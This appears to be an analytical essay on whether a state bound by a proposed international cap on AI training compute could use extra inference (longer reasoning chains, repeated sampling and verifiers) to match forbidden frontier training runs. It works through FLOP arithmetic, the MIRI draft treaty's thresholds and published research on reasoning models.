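# Can national inference capacity replace forbidden frontier pretraining?

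## What would a training cap forbid, and what could a state still run?

A training cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Some proposed international agreements on AI centre on such a cap. They limit computation because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because inspectors can measure it, whereas nobody can yet confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

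A training cap restricts the training of new models, but it need not stop anyone from running existing ones. A state with large data centres could keep running them and use far more computation on each task than users ordinarily do, by having the model reason for longer, attempt a problem many times, or search through candidate solutions. If this extra computation made up for the forbidden training runs, the cap would restrain such a state much less than its text suggests.

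### How developers make a model, and what it takes to run one

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a computer turns input text into output text. Both texts are divided into tokens, units a little shorter than an average English word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer's software has the model predict each next token in a very large amount of data and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Much of a current model's skill at step-by-step reasoning comes from post-training.

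Training produces a file of weights, and using that file on a task is called inference. The chips pass the input through the weights to produce one token, add it to the text, and repeat. Inference doesn't change the weights, however long it runs. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and a later rule can't recall those copies.

Two rules of thumb give the approximate computation these stages need, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Running a model of N parameters, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

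Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^10 × 10^4, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip could do in a fifth of a second at peak speed (real serving is slower). The training run therefore uses as much compute as three billion such answers. A hard question given a hundred times more compute still uses 30 million times less than the training run. This gap makes replacing training with inference look attractive, at least until the number of questions grows large.

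In both estimates, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones, so each token takes about 10^10 FLOP. The 2N figure also leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the text before it, which becomes noticeable when that text is very long.

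### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections and an executive council to make decisions.

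No such cap is in force. The September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), and the November talks in Shenzhen produced a mention of "joint guardrails" but no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US and China have a dialogue for sharing testing methods and plan an alert channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

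The draft contains three limits on training and one on hardware:

- It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over code, data and a compute estimate beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an agreed whitelist.
- Post-training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP per run. All further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever its developer calls it.
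- Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and may change the numbers, subject to a veto by either leading power.

Under the 6ND rule, 10^24 FLOP would let a developer train a model with 10 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion on about 1.7 trillion. The post-training allowance is a tenth of that, 10^23 FLOP, which would still cover roughly 3 trillion tokens for a sparse model with 5.1 billion active parameters.

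The hardware limit backs up the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half of their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model in secret but would need far longer to break the main prohibition. But a serving cluster of ten thousand H100s, running at the same rate, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A state that keeps large clusters for lawful inference could break the prohibition quickly, so its permission to run them depends on convincing inspectors that it uses them for nothing else.

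### What the draft leaves a state free to run

The draft defines a training run as a computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Long reasoning, repeated attempts and search do not change the parameters, so the FLOP thresholds do not apply to them. The draft also does not limit how much inference a state may run, in total or on a single task. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues name running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips, and they list continued use of AI chips as one of the incentives for joining. A state that does not join would find it hard to buy the chips, because members would refuse such sales by default.

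Inference would still face some regulation. Article VII puts every declared cluster under continuous verification, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared workloads. If the inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. The technical body may also limit the chips' speed or the bandwidth between them to distinguish inference from training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections could serve models but not train large ones. A bandwidth limit would probably not hinder repeated attempts at a problem much, because separate attempts can run on separate servers that hardly need to communicate. A limit on chip speed would hinder them more.

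The draft also lets the executive council limit yearly production of AI chips to replacing old ones and "modest expansion for approved applications", and it restricts research into more efficient chips. A state's inference fleet could therefore stay at roughly the size it had when the state signed.

The other provision, Article VIII, restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence. The commentary on it counts better inference algorithms, as well as better training algorithms, as progress that the ban would need to cover. A state could presumably keep using the reasoning and search techniques it already had. It is much less clear whether its engineers could develop a markedly better search procedure, and the draft leaves that decision to a research-controls division of the technical body. In practice, this kind of research would be hard to separate from ordinary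 work on a serving system, such as deciding which attempts to keep, when to stop, and how to check an answer.

### Why the drafters did not cap inference

Verification is the main reason to cap training rather than inference. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not performing a dangerous task. A cluster helping to design a drug may draw the same power and send the same traffic as one helping to design a better training algorithm. To tell them apart, inspectors would need some view of the prompts and outputs, which can contain state and company secrets. This is why Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They also think it is infeasible to stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded, and feasible only to stop large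 modifications.

The drafters also wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to contribute substantially to the creation of superintelligence. The permission depends on that judgement. If someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, they thought an agreement would have to control both training and inference.

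The team saw that this condition might fail. It describes the inference scaling that began with OpenAI's o-series reasoning models as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on very large training runs, and warns that "the technical situation could deteriorate if action is deferred". It also lists innovations that make much better use of inference among the major risks to the agreement, partly because they could arrive with little warning.

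By December 2026, the judgement behind the permission is sixteen months old and AI has advanced, so the weight given to the warning needs reassessing. Ruiloba Portilla, who worked on the question as a fellow of the same MIRI team but wrote in his own name, compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used to earn them. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off. He still concluded that training thresholds remain viable, because scores levelled off in every period he examined and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. This gives reason to doubt that inference can replace training without limit, but it is less reassuring about a state that needs to make up only a modest gap. The size of that gap depends on the model the state starts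 from.

### The models a capped state would start from

Many existing models exceed the thresholds. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and deliberately chose a lower threshold as a buffer against better algorithms. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4. The table compares some well-known models with the cap, using estimates mostly from the research group Epoch AI.

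| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 cap | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 0.55 | Open | Ruiloba Portilla |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Open | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 | Open | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | Open | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Above 10^25 | More than 10 | Closed | MIRI |

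Under the draft, nobody could train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b again from scratch, but anyone with enough monitored chips could run them. The cap on new training is therefore a poor guide to which models a state could use. On the day the agreement took effect, a state's base model (the trained model with fixed weights to which it applies the extra inference) could be one trained with several times 10^24 FLOP.

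These models are also old by now. Thorbecke mentions that the Chinese developer Zhipu has been releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 in stages, after security reviews. A state signing today would choose among models of that generation. These newer models may well have used more training compute than the figures in the table, and their developers have had more time to improve data and methods.

States would also start from unequal positions. The United States and China host developers with closed models, and the draft would let those models keep running in monitored data centres. Thorbecke notes, for instance, that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. A country without a leading developer would have the open-weight models, whatever access foreign companies sold it, and anything it could train under the cap.

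The starting point changes the size of the problem considerably. Take a rival model trained with 10^26 FLOP, purely as an illustration. A state that starts with a new model trained right at the cap has a hundredfold difference in training compute to make up. If it starts with gpt-oss-120b, the difference is twentyfold. With a closed model of its own at 10^26 FLOP there is nothing to make up, and extra inference would carry it past the old frontier instead. (Raw FLOP is a rough measure here, because a newer model gets more out of each operation.)

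### What "frontier-level" has to mean

Whether inference can replace the forbidden training depends on the task, the volume of work, and the chip time and money each task takes. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens helped gpt-oss-120b much more than its smaller counterpart on a scientific coding benchmark, while the smaller model gained more on a test of tool use, so parity on one kind of work implies little about another. A state may also be able to run a great deal of inference on a few hundred research problems but not on every civil servant's daily requests. The chip time and money per task depend on the exchange rate between training and inference, meaning the factor by which inference per task must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

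The last is the frontier itself. If every developer obeys the cap, it stays at the best models that existed when the agreement began, and a state without one of those models has a fixed target to reach. If a rival stays outside the agreement or cheats, the frontier keeps advancing. Better algorithms would advance it even without larger training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, and a capped state that honoured the research ban would have to make up that difference with inference as well.

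We need to know on which tasks a state could match the success rate of a model from a larger, forbidden training run, using only a base model it may lawfully run and chips it may lawfully keep. We also need to know how many of those tasks the state could do in a year, what each would cost, and whether the answers would still hold if frontier models kept improving.

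## How does a longer reasoning chain improve a fixed model?

The simplest way to use more inference on a task is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token still takes about the same amount of computation, but the model can base its answer on its written reasoning as well as the question.

### How intermediate steps help

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below it. If a model with 50 layers must answer in a single token, it can carry out at most 50 layers of computation in sequence, however hard the question is. If it writes an intermediate result first, the serving software adds that result to the text, and the model can use it to compute every later token. A chain of 10,000 tokens allows up to 500,000 layers of computation in sequence.

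A longer reasoning chain helps because each line is only a small step from the lines above it. A model may well fail to calculate 47 × 36 in one go, but it can more easily write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs such a trace.

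More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others. A chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no error, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1%. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops to 0.1%, and the chances rise to 90% and 61%. These made-up numbers show that a long chain is of little use unless the model can recover from its mistakes. It can do so in principle, because its earlier steps are part of its input. It can redo a calculation, note that the two results disagree, and try another route.

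A long chain builds on its earlier steps, unlike repeated sampling, in which each attempt starts from scratch. However, long chains are slow to generate. Each token depends on the ones before it, so adding chips does little to speed up a single chain. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours.

### Why long chains needed reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way people write it, and people mostly publish finished solutions without their failed attempts. A model with only pretraining could write out steps when asked, and this often improved its answers. But it had seen relatively few examples of someone noticing a mistake and correcting it, so after making a mistake it tended to continue as though the mistaken step were correct.

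*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on worked examples teaches a model the content of the reasoning but not the procedure that produced it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems comes closer to teaching the procedure. In the recipe that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its R1 model, as Raschka describes it, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer. The program is a symbolic algebra tool for mathematics, and a compiler or a set of tests for code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

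The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. DeepSeek also tried using the intermediate steps as a training signal, but this did not help. Even without a reward for intermediate steps, the model learned to write explanations, backtrack and correct itself, presumably because attempts that did so more often ended in correct answers. *e3* (2025) attributes much of this effect to the updates that make wrong attempts less likely. These updates pushed models towards longer answers and more exploration, whereas imitation only supplies examples to copy.

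Forcing an ordinary model to keep reasoning does not have the same effect. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this by appending "Wait" or a similar phrase each time a model was about to stop, up to eight times. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's own method handled this better than the alternatives for up to six rounds, but its accuracy dipped at eight. The same model trained with an older method, which imitates the model's own successful solutions, got worse throughout. These were small models with short token budgets, so the exact turning points mean little for current systems. The experiment shows that extra tokens can lower accuracy when training has not taught the model to use them.

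### What o1 and R1 gained

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. R1 followed about four months later with open weights. OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning in the first chart, and with the computation used on each problem in the second. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written about inference scaling, read the second chart as showing a rise from about 20% to 80% when inference computation increased a hundredfold.

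Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expressed the benefit of reasoning as an equivalent increase in training compute. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match o1's score. It divided that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 is probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about nine. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate was around ten, with a range from one to a hundred. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

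A gain equivalent to ten times the training compute matters for a training cap, but the estimate is rough. The pairings of models are partly guesswork, there were few data points, and the method ignores other improvements to training, which could make the result too low. The estimate also comes from mathematics and science. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were barely better at working out where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

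The estimate combines two changes, because a reasoning model has had extra training and writes longer answers. To separate them, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted benchmark scores against the number of output tokens and drew a line through the reasoning model's results at different token budgets. The older model scored slightly below the line, and Ord counted that gap as the gain from reinforcement learning. He counted the further rise along the line as the gain from longer answers.

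| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Using the same models, Epoch AI had estimated that training and longer answers contributed about equally to the gain, but it measured the effect of training alone by switching off the reasoning model's extended thinking. That version still wrote two to three times as much as the older model, so some of the gain credited to training came from length. Ord's correction seems right to me, although it rests on one pair of models from one company.

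The reinforcement learning taught the model to use an answer 30 times as long, so the table isn't evidence that a state could have had most of these gains without it. Once a developer has paid for that training, anyone running the model benefits from it but pays for the extra tokens on every task. A state that starts from R1 or gpt-oss-120b, both reasoning models, already has the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated and can't count it again towards closing a gap with a rival's reasoning model.

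Later figures from Anthropic support this. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. In *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, the successor to o1, but scored 137 against o3's 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's better pretraining did not make up for its lack of reasoning training, although these scores, too, combine the effects of that training and of the longer answers it made useful.

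### Working past the context window

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model decides what to do next. This loop can fill the context window quickly. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work this way for hours or days. Tools make long runs more productive because they bring in outside evidence. For example, a failed test is a better sign of a mistake than the model's rereading of its code.

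To keep going, the agent has to compress its history. Wu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a simple way to do this for mathematical reasoning. The model reasons for a limited number of tokens, then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The software discards the full reasoning and gives the model only the problem and the summary. The model starts reasoning again from these, and updates the summary at the end of each round. The method works because a model is often better at improving a summarised attempt than at solving the problem from scratch, and because much of a long trace is not needed later.

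The researchers trained a model of 4 billion parameters to work from such summaries, with a training budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from a 2025 Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, its accuracy rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000, or 32 times the training budget. On a set of olympiad-style questions, it rose from 41% at 16,000 tokens to 58% at 256,000, passing Qwen3-235B, a model with almost 60 times as many parameters that used ordinary decoding. The trained model also did better than its base model on a science benchmark, though this training covered only mathematics. This is good evidence that compression can extend a chain a long way, but a contest problem fits into a short summary much more easily than a large software project. An agent that drops the wrong detail from its summary may repeat work or build on a false result.

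A long agent run does not necessarily show that extra reasoning improves results. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from doing a longer task that needs more tokens anyway, just as a person takes about twice as long to do twice as much work. For judging whether inference can replace pretraining, the relevant evidence is whether a model succeeds more often at the same task when it can use more compute.

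### Compute extrapolation

Reinforcement learning limits how long a reasoning chain can usefully be. During training, the model earns a reward only for attempts that finish within a fixed number of tokens. Wu and colleagues write that the model may learn to stop near that limit even when a problem needs more work, and that if it does continue, it is working from text unlike any in its training and often becomes repetitive.

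In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) draws a general distinction from this. Some models improve with more compute per task only up to the maximum used per task in training. Others keep improving beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. If training included chains of up to 100,000 tokens, a model without compute extrapolation would do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 were models of this kind.

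A single unusually long training task would distort a definition based on the maximum, so Tillman uses a percentile. He sets N at the level where 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N FLOP or less. He then describes extrapolation with two quantities:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If it rises until 20N and then levels off, the ceiling is 20x.
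- The slope compares performance beyond N with the trend below it. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, the slope at a larger budget C is the number p for which f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)] equals the measured performance.

Suppose N is 10^17 FLOP, the model solves 50% of tasks at that budget, and the fitted curve rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At 10^19 FLOP, or 100N, the curve predicts 70%. If the model solves 60%, it has gained 10 points instead of the predicted 20, so the slope is 0.5. If it still solves 60% at 1,000N, where the curve predicts 80%, the ceiling is 100x and the slope at that budget is 1/3.

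A shallower slope greatly increases the compute needed for the same gain. On the old trend, 10 more points would have taken ten times as much compute. With a slope of 0.5 they take a hundred times as much, and with a slope of 0.25 they would take ten thousand times as much. A state could therefore have a model with a very high ceiling and still lack the compute to reach it.

Tillman thinks laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects high ceilings to be easier to achieve in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Published research fits his timeline. In June 2025, *e3* tested several reasoning models at 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and found that they extrapolated poorly. Wu and colleagues report that earlier training methods levelled off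 at three to four times the training budget, while their own model reached 32 times in February 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that newer models make better use of large budgets, so their lead over older models grows with the budget.

This evidence does not establish how far the leading commercial models extrapolate. Outsiders can measure how performance changes with the budget, but they don't know N, because developers do not publish how much compute each training task used. A model that keeps improving up to ten million tokens may be extrapolating, or its developer may have trained it on very long tasks. The difference hardly matters to a state that already has the model, but it matters a great deal to one that has to do the training itself.

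### What the cap does to chain length

How far a state can usefully lengthen a chain therefore depends on its base model's post-training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference might be unable to use most of it. If Tillman is right about R1, a state that relies on R1 would reach this limit early. It could use its spare chips to run more chains, but much longer chains would not help until someone trained the model further.

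The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to that further training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate each attempt before it is trained on it, which raises the compute per token by about a third. For gpt-oss-120b, the limit then allows roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, enough for 24 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. It allows only about 240,000 agent runs of 10 million tokens each, which would cover fewer than 4,000 problems at 64 attempts per problem. A model with ten times as many active parameters would get a tenth as many attempts. The limit therefore allows ample training to teach a small or sparse model to reason at moderate length, but much less training directly on work that takes days.

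A cap that covered only pretraining would leave this route open and give developers a reason to put more effort into it. Ord suggested that a threshold might be lower, such as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He conceded that this would make the rule more complex and its boundaries less clear.

Compute extrapolation also weakens the post-training limit, because a model that learns from short attempts and then works at 32 times their length needs far less training compute than one trained at full length. The draft's whitelist of training techniques and its restrictions on research might keep a state from developing such a method after signing. They would do less to stop it from using methods that were already public, some of which need no training. Wu and colleagues found that summarising and restarting helped their base model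 even before any extra training, although the trained version improved considerably more.

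## When do repeated attempts and search find better answers?

A state can also use spare chips to run a model on the same problem many times and keep one of the answers. A large cluster can run a thousand attempts in about the time one takes. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with longer reasoning chains, using a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Longer chains needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

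Repeated attempts and search help only if at least one attempt is correct and there is a way to tell it apart from the wrong ones. More chips make a correct attempt more likely, but they help much less with identifying it.

### The chance that one of k attempts succeeds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is what remains:

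pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Setting this to one half and solving for k gives the number of attempts needed for an even chance, which is about 0.7/p when p is small.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Even the number of attempts in the last row takes little compute. An attempt of 10,000 tokens by gpt-oss-120b takes about 10^14 FLOP, so 6,932 attempts would occupy one H100 for around twelve minutes at peak speed. But the compute needed grows in inverse proportion to p. At p = 10^-8, the same chip would need 80 days to reach an even chance of success. At p = 10^-10, an even chance on a single problem would take 7 × 10^23 FLOP, most of what the MIRI draft allows for an entire training run.

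A model that samples its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is rarely exactly zero. But a p of 10^-10 is zero for practical purposes. The state also can't easily tell whether p is high enough for more attempts to help. After ten thousand failures in a row, it knows only that p is probably below 0.0003, so success could still come within a few thousand more attempts or never.

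In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that repeated sampling helped some models but not others on a set of competitive programming problems. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts per problem. Eight Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

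### Why a benchmark average hides the hard problems

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Using a benchmark's average success rate in it gives too high a result, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, a paper on planning training runs around repeated sampling. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, one with p = 0.54 and one with p = 0. From the average of 0.27, the formula would predict 96% success after ten attempts. The true figure is 50%, because the model has almost certainly solved the first problem by then and will never solve the second.

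Real benchmarks behave similarly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solved 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts per problem would produce at least one correct answer on 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally difficult, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

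This spread of difficulty also explains the shape of the curves in such studies. Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, often rose smoothly as the number of attempts increased ten-thousandfold. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out a puzzle in this result. The chance of still having no solution to any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance across the benchmark falls more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts.

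This is because after k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose chance p of being solved in a single attempt is below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the unsolved share. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. With b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse, that a power law in the average implies a tail of very hard problems.

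A smooth curve therefore predicts how many problems in a large collection more attempts will solve. It is little help in predicting whether they will solve a particular problem, which is what matters to a state with one specific weapon design or cipher in mind.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of using several. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added 5 percentage points, but it added 1.6. Much stronger systems also share failures. Of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of 175 systems that developers had submitted.

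### Choosing one answer

Brown and colleagues showed that repeated attempts can produce many correct answers that the usual selection methods fail to pick. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly by the best of these selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

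The simplest method is majority voting, which groups identical final answers and returns the most common one. With more attempts, the result settles on the answer the model produces most often. If the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, more attempts make the wrong result more likely. If the wrong answers are scattered, 30% can be enough for the correct answer to win. Voting also helps little with programs or essays, since two of them rarely match exactly.

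Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer is usually another language model, either trained to predict whether an answer is correct or prompted to judge it. Unlike voting, this can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. But a larger N makes it more likely that at least one wrong answer gets an exceptionally high score. Iyengar proved that as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. The scorer may be more or less reliable in that range than it is on average.

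In his measurements, a scorer that combined many weaker ones picked correct answers to 86% of competition mathematics problems from 4 candidates and 93% from 64. On GPQA's science questions, the same scorer picked correct answers to only about 43%, while filtering the candidates with a single model judge achieved 46–49%. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about 3 percentage points of its maximum by the tenth answer. With a learned scorer, then, making thousands of attempts is often little better than making about ten.

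Exact checking removes this limit. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes proves the formal statement. The success rate therefore equals pass@k. If a checker sometimes rejects valid answers, the model can usually make more attempts. Most fields have no exact checker, so how much a state gains from repeated attempts depends heavily on the task.

Software tests lie in between. Brown and colleagues raised an open model's success on SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. However, the researchers counted an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the grading tests. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests, and would have to write them or choose among the attempts another way.

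### How a verifier's errors limit the gain

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. Among all attempts, a share p are correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. If the software returns one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar's full formula multiplies the expression by the probability that the verifier has accepted at least one attempt. That probability approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, so the expression is an upper limit that more sampling cannot raise.

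| Chance per attempt (p) | Ceiling if 1% of wrong answers pass | Ceiling if 0.01% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 50.0% |

A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred is good enough for a problem the model solves one time in ten. If the model solves the problem only one time in ten thousand, the same verifier is nearly useless, because it accepts about a hundred wrong answers for every correct one. To reach problems the model solves a tenth as often, a state needs ten times as many attempts and a verifier that accepts wrong answers a tenth as often, but a larger cluster provides only the attempts.

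Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to check which programs were actually correct. For several weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

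They also counted the harm from wrong answers. If accepting a faulty program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. The models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, so the programs that passed later came mostly from hard exercises, where a passing program was more likely to be faulty. In work where a hidden error does serious harm, such as security software, extra attempts can do more harm than good if the verifier is weak.

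The error rate also depends on the model. In Iyengar's repetition of this experiment with 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models do worse, because GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong programs, and those were presumably closer to being right. These are old models and short exercises, so the rates will not carry over to current systems, but a state that upgrades its base model would still have to measure again how often wrong programs pass its tests.

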